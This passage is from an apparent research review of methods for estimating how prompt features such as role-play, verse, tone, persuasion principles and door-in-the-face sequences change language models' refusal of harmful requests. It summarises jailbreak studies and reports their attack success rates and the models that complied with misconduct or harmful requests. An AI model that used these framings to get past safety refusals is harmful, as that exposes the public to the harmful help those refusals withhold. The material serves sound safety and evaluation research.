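In *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) developed a method for dealing with these side effects. They were studying reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, and wanted to know how much the scores depend on properties such as length or sentiment.

The naive estimator is the difference in mean score between texts with the feature and texts without it, which includes any confounding. The other two estimators use rewrites. Let $s(p)$ be the score of text $p$, and let $\text{Re}(p,t)$ be a rewrite of $p$ with the feature switched on ($t=1$) or off ($t=0$).

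| | Text has the feature | Text lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | $s(p)-s(\text{Re}(p,0))$ | $s(\text{Re}(p,1))-s(p)$ |
| Double rewrite | $s(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(p,0),1))-s(\text{Re}(p,0))$ | $s(\text{Re}(p,1))-s(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(p,1),0))$ |

The double-rewrite procedure has four steps:

1. Rewrite each text to reverse the feature.
2. Rewrite the result to restore the feature's original value.
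3. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the feature from the score of the one with it.
4. Average these differences. The average over texts that originally had the feature estimates the effect on the treated, and the average over the others estimates the effect on the untreated. Weighting the two by their shares of the collection gives the average treatment effect.

The score of the original text never enters the calculation.

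For jailbreak prompts, the score is the probability of compliance. Suppose a prompt without role-play succeeds 30% of the time, adding role-play raises this by 10 points, and the rewriter also tidies the prompt, which lowers it by 8. The first rewrite then succeeds 30 + 10 − 8 = 32% of the time, so comparing it with the original gives an effect of only 2 points. The second rewrite removes the role-play but leaves the prompt tidy, so it succeeds 22% of the time. The difference between the two rewrites is the correct 10 points.

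For a prompt that already contains role-play and succeeds 40% of the time, a single rewrite errs in the other direction. Removing the role-play and tidying the prompt lowers its success rate to 22%, an apparent effect of 18 points. The two errors would cancel in a collection with equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, but only if tidying changed the success rate of both kinds equally. Double rewriting gives an estimate of 10 points for each kind separately.

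### The two assumptions

Reber and colleagues divide a text into the feature $T$, properties $Z$ that the rewriter never alters, and properties $\xi$ that it may alter. Their first assumption is that each rewrite draws new values of $\xi$ from the same distribution, whether the rewriter is adding the feature or removing it. A rewriter that always corrects spelling satisfies this. The second is that the altered properties add to the score without interacting with anything else:

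$$s=a(T,Z)+b(\xi).$$

The expected difference between the two rewrites is then

$$a(1,Z)+E[b(\xi)]-a(0,Z)-E[b(\xi)]=a(1,Z)-a(0,Z),$$

which is the effect of the feature on that text. The feature may interact with properties that the rewriter leaves alone. Role-play could work well for one topic and badly for another, for example, as long as the topic survives rewriting.

Reber and colleagues prove that under these assumptions the estimates are right on average and become precise as data accumulate. They use these sufficient conditions to show that imperfect rewrites can give correct answers. They do not claim that the assumptions usually hold.

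If only the second fails, double rewriting still estimates an isolated effect of the feature, but for prompts whose remainders are in the rewriter's style. This effect may differ from the effect on the prompts that people wrote.

### Tests on reward models

The clearest test used film reviews and examined whether starting with a vowel affected a review's score, which it should not. Reber and colleagues added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to change only the opening letter, but it also corrected the errors. One misspelled review scored −7.6, while its rewrite and the rewrite of that rewrite both scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate is therefore −2.0, and the double-rewrite estimate is 0. Across the data set, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the researchers added more errors, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed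 near zero.

A second test used a sentiment classifier instead of the reward model and estimated the effect of length, which should hardly affect how positive a review sounds. The researchers resampled about 9,000 reviews so that the correlation between length and sentiment ranged from zero, with half the positive and half the negative reviews long, to perfect, with all the positive reviews long and all the negative ones short. The naive estimate rose sharply as the correlation grew. Both rewriting estimates were close to zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards with increasing correlation.

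Reber and colleagues then applied the method to leading reward models, where the true effects are unknown. Many researchers believe that reward models are biased towards long answers. The naive estimates support this belief, but the effect of length was much smaller under double rewriting, and they suggest that the apparent bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. One of the models had been designed to correct several biases of another, including its bias towards length. According to the double-rewrite estimates, the correction achieved less than it seemed to and may have introduced a penalty on complex answers.

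"Length" in these results means whatever GPT-4o changes when asked to make an answer longer and alter nothing else. People may write long answers because they have more to explain, and a reward model could give higher scores for that explanation without giving them for extra words. An estimate of how a jailbreak prompt's length affects compliance would likewise depend on what the rewriting model changes.

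### Rewriters that refuse

A language model asked to rewrite a jailbreak prompt may refuse, though it would have no reason to refuse a film review. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, the rewriting model refused 40 of 200 edits. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports refusals even for edits to social media posts on contested topics. Its researchers detected the refusals with a language model, which they found more reliable than keyword matching, and excluded those cases from the analysis.

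Removing the prompts that the rewriter refuses to edit keeps the comparison fair for the rest, since each is compared with a version of itself. However, the estimate then applies only to the remaining prompts. Suppose the rewriter refuses the 200 most blatant of 1,000 prompts, and the target model would refuse all 200 with or without role-play. If role-play adds 10 points to each of the other 800, the average effect over all 1,000 is 8 points, but the estimate is 10.

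A rewriter can also respond to a text instead of rewriting it. GPT-4o often answered texts phrased as questions, so Reber and colleagues explicitly instructed it not to. The risk is greater with jailbreak prompts, which consist largely of questions and commands. Some texts also have no sensible version with the feature reversed. When GPT-4o was asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, it produced a question about clothes being "annoyingly the same size". Similarly, removing the fictional scene from a prompt that contains nothing else may leave no coherent text.

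### Rewriters that soften the request

A rewriter that accepts the task may still make the harmful request milder, for example by leaving out a detail. This lowers measured compliance if the judge looks for the specific harmful help sought in the original request, because the model can answer the milder prompt in full without giving that help. It raises measured compliance if the judge only checks whether the model answered the prompt it received.

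Softening also loses information, unlike correcting spelling. The second rewrite starts from the first, so it cannot restore a detail that the first one dropped. The table shows what double rewriting would estimate if role-play raises the success rate from 30% to 40% and each softening lowers it by 8 points.

| When the rewriter softens the request | Estimate for prompts without role-play | Estimate for prompts with role-play |
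|---|---|---|
| Once, at the first rewrite | 10 | 10 |
| Only when adding role-play | 10 | 2 |
| Only when removing role-play | 18 | 10 |
| A little more at every rewrite | 18 | 2 |

In the second row, removing the role-play from a prompt that starts with it lowers the success rate from 40% to 30%. Restoring the role-play adds 10 points, but the softening subtracts 8, so the final version succeeds 32% of the time and the estimated effect is only 2 points. The estimate is correct for a prompt that starts without role-play, because the softening happens in the first rewrite and affects both versions being compared.

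In the last row, a single rewrite would have given 2 points for prompts without role-play and 18 for prompts with it. Double rewriting only swaps the errors. A safety-trained rewriter is arguably most likely to soften the prompt when adding role-play, since it is being asked to build something that resembles an attack. The case in the second row is therefore a realistic danger, and an analyst who estimated only the effect on the treated would conclude that role-play hardly matters.

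### Why effects on compliance do not simply add

The additivity assumption is plausible for some reward scores, which have no natural floor or ceiling in the relevant range. A probability of compliance can't go below 0 or above 1, and many prompts are near one of those limits. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports how much harmfulness scores, from 0 to 1, vary between responses to the same prompt. The average standard deviation was 0.045 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.230 for the most variable of four models. If half the responses to a prompt scored 0 and half scored 1, the standard deviation would be 0.5. For a model like GPT-OSS-20B, most prompts evidently produce much the same result every time, though some of them may consistently get middling scores.

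Suppose role-play triples the odds of compliance, and the rewriter's tidying divides them by nine. If an original prompt without role-play succeeds 50% of the time, adding role-play raises that to 75%, an effect of 25 percentage points. After tidying, the same prompt succeeds 10% of the time without role-play and 25% with it, so double rewriting estimates the effect as 15 points. The effect of tidying cancels in the odds ratio, which is 3 in both comparisons, but not in the percentage-point difference.

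An analyst who believes that effects multiply the odds could estimate the tripling from the rewrites and apply it to the original prompt's 50% compliance rate, which recovers the 25 points. This requires an accurate compliance rate for each version of each prompt. If a prompt fails in all ten attempts, its estimated odds are zero, but its true success rate could plausibly be from 0 to 20%.

How harmful a request looks probably interacts with its framing. For *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers rewrote refused prompts to invite a different kind of refusal on the same topic. Four of six kinds of rewriting shifted the reasons Gemma 2 9B gave for refusing. The paper suggests that the other two failed because an evidently harmful request draws a safety refusal however it is phrased. RATE permits this interaction if the rewriter leaves the request's harmfulness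 unchanged. If the rewriter softens the request, harmfulness becomes one of the altered properties and the second assumption fails. For example, role-play might have a large effect on the original request and none on a version so mild that the model answers it anyway.

### Checking the rewrites

The most important check is whether both versions ask for the same thing. Reviewers who see the full prompts can tell which one uses role-play, and this may influence their judgment. Instead, one person can write down what each version requests, without the framing, and another can compare the two descriptions without knowing which is which. If the request is a separate passage, the rewriter can change only the surrounding text, and the analyst can confirm that the request is identical in both versions.

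Re-annotation means labelling every rewrite again for the feature and for other properties such as tone and topic, and measuring its length. It can detect side effects that change with the feature, such as an urgent tone that appears whenever the rewriter adds role-play and disappears whenever the rewriter removes role-play. Double rewriting cannot cancel these side effects, because they always differ between the version with the feature and the version without it.

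Imperfect edits are common. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), annotators who checked a language model's edits to research papers judged 91.3% plausible but only 79.4% minimal. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses two judge models to score each rewrite from 1 to 10 on whether it changes the intended feature and little else. One judge is also the rewriter, so the second is a useful safeguard, although both models may overlook the same changes.

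The restoration check compares the original prompt with the second rewrite, which has the same value of the feature. In the first worked example, compliance falls from 30% to 22%, so tidying lowered it by 8 points. Reber and colleagues ran this check on sentiment and found that the second rewrite did not restore the original distribution of rewards, so an estimate from a single rewrite would have been biased. If compliance returns to its original rate, side effects are less of a concern, though two opposite side effects could have cancelled out.

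A failed restoration does not show whether double rewriting has worked. In the table of softening, success rates end up 8 points below the original both where the estimate is right and where softening in one direction has made it wrong. Another check is to rewrite the prompt a third time. The first and third rewrites have the same value of the feature, so they should succeed equally often if side effects neither accumulate nor depend on direction. In the table, their success rates differ in every case where the estimate is wrong. For example, if the rewriter softens only when adding role-play, a prompt that starts with role-play succeeds 30% of the time after the first rewrite and 22% after the third. But with the same rewriter, the rates also differ for a prompt that starts without role-play, at 32% and 24%, although its estimate is correct. Equal rates are therefore some evidence that the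 estimate is right, but unequal rates show only that it may be wrong.

### Comparison with a plain paraphrase

Even a faithful rewrite changes some words, and models can react to any change of wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and a model's answer changed in 14.9% of cases. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, the answer changed in 14.1%. They argue that every edit combines the intended change with the particular words used to make it, and that researchers should compare its effect with that of a paraphrase.

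The paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the edit being tested. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of words changed from 5% to 60%, the share of answers that flipped rose from 6% to 14% on one medical task. They also reanalyzed a study on gender and writing style using matched paraphrases as the baseline, and only 5 of 120 tests were significant. Repeating the unchanged prompt is a weaker baseline because it measures only the variation from random sampling. Of 24 combinations of edit, task and model, 14 had effects larger than that variation, but only 2 of those had effects larger than that of paraphrasing.

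However, counting changed answers ignores their direction. Suppose adding role-play changes 15% of responses from refusal to compliance and none from compliance to refusal, while a paraphrase changes 7% in each direction. The two edits change almost the same share of responses (15% and 14%), but role-play raises the compliance rate by 15 points and the paraphrase leaves it unchanged. Yang and colleagues also use a regression that takes direction into account. In one test, changing a biography's gender from male to female shifted a model's predictions away from "professor" and towards "nurse" by about half a unit of log-odds, yet the share of answers that flipped was only 0.7 percentage points higher than with paraphrasing. A study of jailbreak prompts that records one yes-or-no response per version could easily miss a shift of that size.

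Instead of rewriting a prompt twice in sequence, the analyst can compare two separate rewrites of the original, one that changes the feature and one that only rephrases. Each version passes through the rewriter once, so softening cannot accumulate. In the last row of the softening table, this design gives the correct 10 points for both kinds of prompt. However, the rewriter may edit more lightly when told to rephrase than when told to add a character. If this design and double rewriting agreed, that would be better evidence than either result alone.

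### Predicting outcomes that nobody can observe

*Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* used the paraphrase design to study whether angrier Reddit posts lead readers to blame the author. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write an angrier version of each post and a rephrased version with the same level of anger. GPT, which they tried first, barely raised the anger, so the choice of model can determine whether the rewrite changes the intended feature.

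In real applications of this kind, readers never saw the rewritten posts, so the outcomes have to be predicted. The method, CausalDANN, trains a BERT model on texts with known outcomes and applies it to the rewritten ones. Since these differ from the training texts, a second part of the network tries to tell the two groups apart, and training penalises representations that let it succeed:

$$L=L_{\text{outcome}}-\lambda L_{\text{domain}}.$$

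Here $L_{\text{domain}}$ is the error in telling the groups apart, and $\lambda$ sets how much that error counts.

The researchers tested the method with simulated outcomes, including verdicts from language models. The table gives the average error in the estimated effect on a yes-or-no outcome, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

| | Positive reviews and clicks | Top comments and blame | Anger and blame |
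|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | 27.29 | 3.43 | 154.61 |
| Doubly robust | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary BERT | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| CausalDANN | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

On the review and anger data, weighting failed because the propensity scores were close to 0 or 1. CausalDANN's advantage over ordinary BERT is small relative to the variation between runs. In the review test, a positive review raised the log-odds of a click by 0.8, which is at most 20 percentage points, so an error of 9 points is at least 45% of the true effect.

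If the penalty worked completely, the angrier posts and the others would have the same distribution of representations. The average predicted outcome would then be the same for both, and the estimated effect would be zero. The method can therefore detect an effect only if the representations keep some information about the treatment.

As with Text-Transport, prediction is useful for jailbreak prompts mainly when the target model is no longer available.

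### Edits compared with structural counterfactuals

None of these studies had access to the true alternative version of a real text. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, built a benchmark that supplies one. They began with a causal graph, a set of rules for how properties influence each other. In their data set of job applications, for example, gender affects education and work experience. GPT-4o wrote each text from a list of property values, a persona and a template. To create what they call a structural counterfactual, the researchers changed one property, updated the properties that depend on it according to the graph, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona, template and random terms.

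Toker and colleagues then tested methods for estimating how much each change would alter a classifier's prediction for an individual text. Having Gemini 1.5 Pro edit the text gave an average error of 0.55, where 0 is perfect. Matching instead uses existing texts that have the desired property and are otherwise similar, according to a model trained to predict the outcome. Its average error was 0.34. Editing ranked the effects of two changes correctly about half the time, compared with about three quarters for matching. Language-model edits had performed best in an earlier benchmark, where people had created the counterfactuals by editing texts. Toker and colleagues conclude that scores on such benchmarks depend more on how well a method imitates human editing than on how well it reflects the way the texts came about.

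This result is a reason for caution about single edits, but it does not rule out rewriting for jailbreak prompts. The benchmark scores estimated effects on individual texts, and errors in those estimates may partly cancel in an average. It also did not test double rewriting. Unlike matching, rewriting does not require overlap, meaning similar prompts with and without the feature.

Structural counterfactuals also differ from minimal edits because they include every downstream effect of the change. If role-play makes prompts longer, a structural counterfactual without role-play would be shorter, whereas a rewriter told to change nothing else should try to preserve the length. Toker and colleagues tried four sets of instructions on the job applications, from naming only the desired change to listing which other properties could vary, and the errors ranged only from 0.54 to 0.59. The analyst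 therefore has to decide whether length may change, tell the rewriter, and measure the rewrites' lengths to check whether it followed the instruction.

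## What controlled changes to prompts have shown about refusal

Researchers can estimate a feature's effect from existing prompts, then test the estimate by rewriting some of those prompts and checking whether models respond as predicted. Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) did this for refusal in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do About It*. Other experiments have changed style, persuasion, role-play or the preceding conversation, but often the prompt's length or content changed too.

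### Associations checked against rewrites

The misconduct study used a benchmark of 270 research scenarios, each with four requests for help with misconduct, ranging from blatant to covert, and one harmless request. GPT-5.5 labelled the 1,080 misconduct requests for nine features. On a sample of 370, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.85 and 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

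Meguimtsop and Acuna estimated associations by comparing refusal rates with and without each feature, holding fixed how blatant the request was, the type of misconduct and the user's intent. They also ran an experiment in which they picked 50 prompts for each of four features and had the language model Claude Fable 5.1 change only that feature. Eight models then answered both versions of each prompt. The table gives changes in the refusal rate, in percentage points.

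| Feature | Association | Effect of rewriting | 95% interval | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the act is acceptable instead of requesting it | +33 | +36 | 29.7 to 42.2 | 32 |
| States the facts that the output would hide | +9 | +16 | 10.6 to 21.9 | 32 |
| States the user's motive | +7 | +8 | 3.5 to 12.2 | 39 |
| Gives document quality as the goal, instead of misleading others | −7 | −3 | −9.6 to 5.8 | 13 |

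The two methods agree on the direction and order of all four effects. Three of the associations lie inside the interval from rewriting, and the fourth, for hidden facts, is just below it. This is encouraging but modest evidence, since two random orderings of four features would match one time in 24. Meguimtsop and Acuna chose these features because they were consistently associated with refusal. Choosing features this way tends to favour associations exaggerated by chance, but three of the four rewriting effects are larger than the associations.

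The benchmark's design probably explains much of the agreement. Every scenario appears at every level of blatancy, so topic is balanced across the levels, and because the set of versions is fixed, there was little opportunity to keep only prompts that worked. The three properties held fixed also came from the benchmark itself rather than being inferred from the text. Jailbreak prompts collected online have none of these advantages. The analysis supports adjusting for a few well-measured properties, but it didn't use embeddings, so it doesn't test methods that learn or clean a representation.

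The two columns also describe different prompts. The associations come from the full set of misconduct requests, while the experiment used only 116 of 200 planned edits. The rewriting model refused to make 40, and another 44 failed a check that the intended feature had changed and other important ones had not. Before editing, the models refused the remaining prompts 44% to 55% of the time, depending on the feature, compared with 58% for all misconduct requests. The rate may be lower because the rewriting model refused the most blatant prompts, but choosing prompts that lacked a feature associated with refusal would also lower it. For the document-quality goal, only 13 of 50 edits were usable, and the result is compatible with anything from a fall of almost 10 points to a rise of almost 6.

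Even the narrower intervals may understate the uncertainty. The 32 prompts in the first row gave 256 pairs of responses across the eight models, and the interval is about as wide as 256 independent pairs would produce. If the models tend to react similarly to the same rewrite, the true uncertainty is greater.

### Doing, judging and explaining

The edit with the largest effect asks the model to assess an action instead of performing it, so how the judge scores the answer matters a great deal. A model that replies "no, that would be misconduct" has fully answered the question without helping with misconduct, but a judge choosing between refusal and assistance would probably count the reply as a refusal.

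The same models were good at making such judgments. When Meguimtsop and Acuna asked them separately whether fulfilling a request would be misconduct, they said yes for 98% of the most blatant requests and 91% of the most covert. But they refused 85% of the most blatant requests and 33% of the most covert, and they helped with 66% of the most covert requests that they had identified as misconduct. The 36-point effect may therefore mostly reflect the gap between recognising misconduct and declining to take part in it. A question about acceptability removes that gap because it asks the model only to recognise misconduct.

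*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found the opposite result with a different change of task. When researchers rewrote 265 requests to ask only for an explanation, models consistently answered 263 of them. Models had sometimes refused and sometimes answered the original requests, so the study estimates that about 29 would have been answered in all four new attempts by luck, far too few to explain the result.

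Both edits replace a request for action with a request for information, but one raised refusal by 36 points and the other almost eliminated it. Much of this difference is probably due to scoring, because the second study counts an explanation as compliance. The second study also has no paraphrase that keeps the requested content the same, so it cannot separate the effect of changing the task from other effects of having a model rewrite the prompt.

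### Verse and tone

Changes of style are meant to keep the request the same. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-R1 to turn 1,200 harmful requests from prose into verse, then gave both versions to 25 models. The attack success rate was 8.1% for prose and 43.1% for verse. They report no confidence interval for this 35-point difference, but with so many pairs, sampling error is a minor concern.

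The cause of the rise is less clear. Verse brings metaphor, metre, unusual words and often a story, and Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these. They also did not match the two versions in length or include a plain prose rewrite by the same model. They discarded the fewer than 1% of poems that had drifted into another category of harm, but the remaining poems could still make vaguer requests than the originals. They judged a response unsafe if it engaged compliantly with a harmful request, even without specific instructions. A response that played along with a vague poem could therefore count as a successful jailbreak without giving much help.

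In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) studied tone more directly by rewriting 512 harmful requests from three data sets in 11 styles, including polite, fearful, curious and threatening. Sixteen models answered, and GPT-4.1 judged the responses. Their main finding is that changing the style raises the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points.

That figure appears to come from comparing eleven attempts with one. On the 200 requests from the benchmark HarmBench, the success rate averaged across models is 10% for the original wording and 36% after natural-sounding rewrites. No single style exceeds 14%, and an average over styles cannot exceed the best one, so the 36% must count a request as a success if any of several styled versions succeeds. This fits Panda and Rai's remark that large increases show "at least one" style getting past the safeguards.

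Comparing one attempt with one attempt gives a very different picture:

| Wording of HarmBench requests | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.4% |
| Curious | 13.8% |
| Fearful | 13.2% |
| Compassionate | 12.2% |
| Polite | 7.8% |
| Threatening | 2.8% |
| Mean of all 11 styles | 7.4% |

Three styles do slightly better than the original and the other eight do worse. On average, adding a style lowers the success rate by 3 points. Panda and Rai give no uncertainty intervals, which are needed to judge gains as small as the 2 to 3 points for the best styles. The rewrites also add words, and the design doesn't control for length.

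Their proposed defence uses GPT-4.1 to rewrite each styled prompt in a neutral style. If adding and then removing the style changes nothing else, the success rate should return to its original level. For HarmBench, it does return to 11%. For requests from the online collection of Shen and colleagues, the rate was 32% originally but only 6% after neutralising. The edits must have removed something besides the added style, perhaps a jailbreak technique in the original wording or some of the harmful detail.

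### Persuasion and claims of authority

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on seven principles from research on how people persuade each other. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context. They tested each prompt on three reasoning models with requests about six regulated substances, repeating every combination 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. The models complied in 35.3% of conversations with the control prompts and 51.3% of those with the persuasive prompts.

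| Principle | Control | With principle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment: a related request comes first | 47% | 83% | 36 points |
| Unity: a shared identity | 23% | 45% | 22 points |
| Social proof: others do the same | 57% | 76% | 19 points |
| Authority: an expert is asking | 25% | 35% | 10 points |
| Scarcity: time is short | 54% | 63% | 9 points |
| Liking: praise | 19% | 26% | 7 points |
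| Reciprocity: a favour | 24% | 31% | 7 points |

Each figure comes from 9,000 conversations, so random variation between responses would move a difference by only about 1.5 points in either direction. All seven differences are statistically significant, as are 19 of the 21 differences for individual models. But each principle was tested with only one pair of wordings, and running more conversations with the same pair would not show how another wording would do. For this reason, Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of principles.

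The control prompts are all requests for the same kind of help with the same six substances, but compliance ranges from 19% to 57% depending on their wording. That 38-point spread is larger than the effect of any principle, so it was essential to compare each principle's prompt with its matched control. Comparing the social proof prompt with the control for liking would have given a difference of 57 points instead of 19.

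The 16-point average also depends on the choice of requests. Meincke and colleagues selected substances for which models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, where wording can make the most difference. In an earlier pilot, *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found that persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. The pilot used an older model and included an easier request, to insult the user, so the smaller effect in the main study doesn't show that reasoning protects models from persuasion.

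A claim of authority can also make a model refuse more. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused requests from criminal law more often when a claim of legal authority came first. To check whether the extra length or formality was responsible, the researchers tested paraphrases of the claim with the same length and style. Refusals stayed well above the level without a claim, but the size of the increase sometimes depended on the wording. With one model, Apertus, paraphrasing the claim to be a lawyer raised refusals from 34 to 57 out of 200. This 11.5-point change is larger than the whole effect of authority in the persuasion study.

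### What came earlier in the conversation

Unlike the other principles, the commitment principle adds an earlier exchange that the control lacks, so part of its 36-point effect could come from simply having an earlier exchange, whatever its content.

The door-in-the-face study measured that separately. In August 2026, it tested nine models with a technique that involves making a large request, letting the model refuse it, and then making a smaller one. The researchers wrote 60 smaller requests, each asking for a negative opinion about one of a class of institutions. Each smaller request was identical in every condition and was repeated ten times per condition. A response counted as compliant only if two judge models from other providers both labeled it compliant. The table gives compliance rates and the effect of the technique compared with asking directly.

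| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After a refused larger request | Effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 (28.2 to 45.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 (17.2 to 35.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | +16.7 (8.2 to 25.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +13.7 (4.8 to 22.7) |
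| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 (−1.8 to 12.5) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 (−6.0 to 1.7) |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 (−22.7 to −8.3) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 (−25.3 to −6.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 (−31.5 to −15.2) |

The average effect over the nine models is +4.6 points, but almost none of them has an effect close to that. Model size does not explain the differences. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 comply at similar rates when asked directly, yet their effects are in opposite directions.

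The technique's estimated effect also depends on the baseline. Asking a harmless question first lowered compliance on every model, and compared with that condition, the technique raised compliance on all nine models, by 1 to 55 points. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* compares the technique with asking directly, which is the right baseline for a forecaster who wants to know whether people gain by using it. The harmless question is the better baseline for separating the effect of the refused request from the effect of having any earlier turn. In another condition, the model first refused a large request on an unrelated topic. Compliance was higher on all nine models when the refused request was related, by 0.7 to 22.8 points, so the link between the two requests also matters.

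In the persuasion study, which used three of these models, the harmless question lowered compliance by 34.5 points for GPT-5 mini, 10.5 for Gemini 3 Flash and 29.5 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If an earlier turn had the same influence on requests about regulated substances, the effect of commitment itself would be larger than 36 points. But the two studies' requests differ too much to assume this. Even for Claude Opus 5, the door-in-the-face effect changed from +36.5 to −13.3 points when the requests came from public benchmarks, where most refused requests were for something usable rather than an opinion.

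### Taking role-play apart

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* comes closest to testing which part of a jailbreak prompt makes a model comply. Its researchers divided four role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested all eight combinations of these parts with the same harmful requests. They ran the tests on four open-weight models, using 457 requests from two benchmarks.

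Without a persona, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points on average, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Each had a smaller effect when the other was absent. Adding the persona to both raised compliance by another 12.4 points.

These figures also rank the two parts when used alone. Let $s$ be the effect of the scenario alone and $u$ the effect of the closing instructions alone. Adding the parts in either order leads to the same prompt, so

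$$s+53.7=u+38.4,\qquad\text{and}\qquad u=s+15.3.$$

The closing instructions alone raise compliance by 15.3 points more than the scenario alone. But each part's effect depends on whether the other is present, so an analyst who divided the total effect between them would get different shares depending on which part they added first. A regression with one coefficient per feature would not capture this dependence.

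In the study's simpler comparison, refusal rates were between 41.0% and 99.4% for plain requests and at most 10.4% with role-play. For three of the four models, though, the role-play version also removed a general instruction that accompanied the plain request. The eight-way experiment fixed this problem by keeping the instruction policy constant. It did not control for length, since each part adds words and the researchers didn't test neutral text of the same length. The effects were also measured only for these passages, and four prompts are a small sample of the ways to write role-play.

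### Variation across models and requests

Almost every study that reports results by model finds large differences between models. Verse raised the attack success rate by 67.9 points for one DeepSeek model and lowered it by 1.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that resists one literary form may not resist another. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) reports a 71.3% success rate for a narrative framing across 26 models. Anthropic's models averaged 47.5%, compared with less than 35% for an earlier set of hand-written poems. OpenAI's smaller models, which had resisted nearly all the poems, were also much more vulnerable to the narrative framing.

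The effect of a defence also varies between models. Meguimtsop and Acuna added an instruction to assess each request before responding, which raised refusal of misconduct requests from 58% to 87% and of harmless ones from 2% to 6%. For the most covert requests, DeepSeek-V3.2's refusal rate rose from 8.5% to 86%, but Llama 4 Maverick's rose only from 5.6% to 31.1%. The instruction was the same for every request, so differences in its wording cannot explain this gap.

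The effect also varies with the type of harm. In the poetry study, the rise ranged from 24.6 points for sexual content to 44.7 for privacy. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sexual content was the only category in which jailbreak techniques lowered the rate of unsafe responses, from 20.3% to 17.7%. Part of the explanation may be that sexual content had one of the highest rates of unsafe responses before any attack in both studies.

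*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) compared how much phrasing and requested content affect compliance. Heverin took 66 prompts that GPT-4.1 had refused and 65 that GPT-4o had refused, and wrote 25 variations of each using five methods, including role framing and hypothetical conditions. About 5% of the 3,274 responses complied at least partly. The method of variation had little influence. Its association with the outcome was 0.09 for GPT-4.1 and 0.08 for GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Both associations are statistically significant, but Heverin gives no confidence intervals. The type of content mattered more, with GPT-4.1 complying at least partly with 24% of variations asking for ransomware texts and none asking for malware code.

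These results do not isolate the effect of phrasing, because three of the five methods change the amount or kind of detail requested. The study also had no condition that repeated the original prompts unchanged. Every prompt had to be refused once to enter the study, so some would have produced a different answer on a second try without any rewording.

The variations show that vulnerability is concentrated in particular requests. With GPT-4.1, 32% of prompts succeeded at least once, compared with the roughly 74% expected if every prompt had the same 5.3% chance of success on each of 25 independent tries.

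Different framings might also succeed on different requests. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, had a language model write jailbreak prompts for 100 requests using role-play, logical argument or the endorsement of an authority, with up to three rounds of revision. On Mistral-7B, the three framings succeeded for 53%, 55% and 69% of requests, but at least one worked for 88%. On Qwen3-0.6B, the best framing reached 75% and the three together 93%. An evaluator who reported only the best framing would miss 19 successful requests on Mistral-7B and 18 on Qwen3-0.6B.

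Maple and colleagues conclude that the framings complement each other, but luck could produce the same pattern. With a single round on Mistral-7B, the success rates were 19%, 17% and 24%, and 48% of requests succeeded with at least one framing. Three independent tries at those rates would be expected to succeed for

$$1-0.81\times0.83\times0.76=49\%$$

of requests, even if every request were equally vulnerable to each framing. The framings clearly don't all work on the same few requests, because the combined figure would then be close to 24%. But the data cannot show whether role-play suits some requests and authority others, or whether each attempt is partly a matter of chance. Running the same framing three times would help to separate the two explanations.

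The same ambiguity affects any study with one response per version. If a model complies half the time with or without a feature, a quarter of requests will appear to change from refusal to compliance and another quarter from compliance to refusal, even though the feature has no effect. The ten repetitions in the door-in-the-face study make it easier to separate real differences from chance. The effect was higher on Claude Opus 5 than on Gemini 3.1 Pro for 50 of the 60 requests and lower for only one, and most of the variation in effects between requests was real rather than sampling noise.

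## What collections of jailbreak prompts can and cannot show

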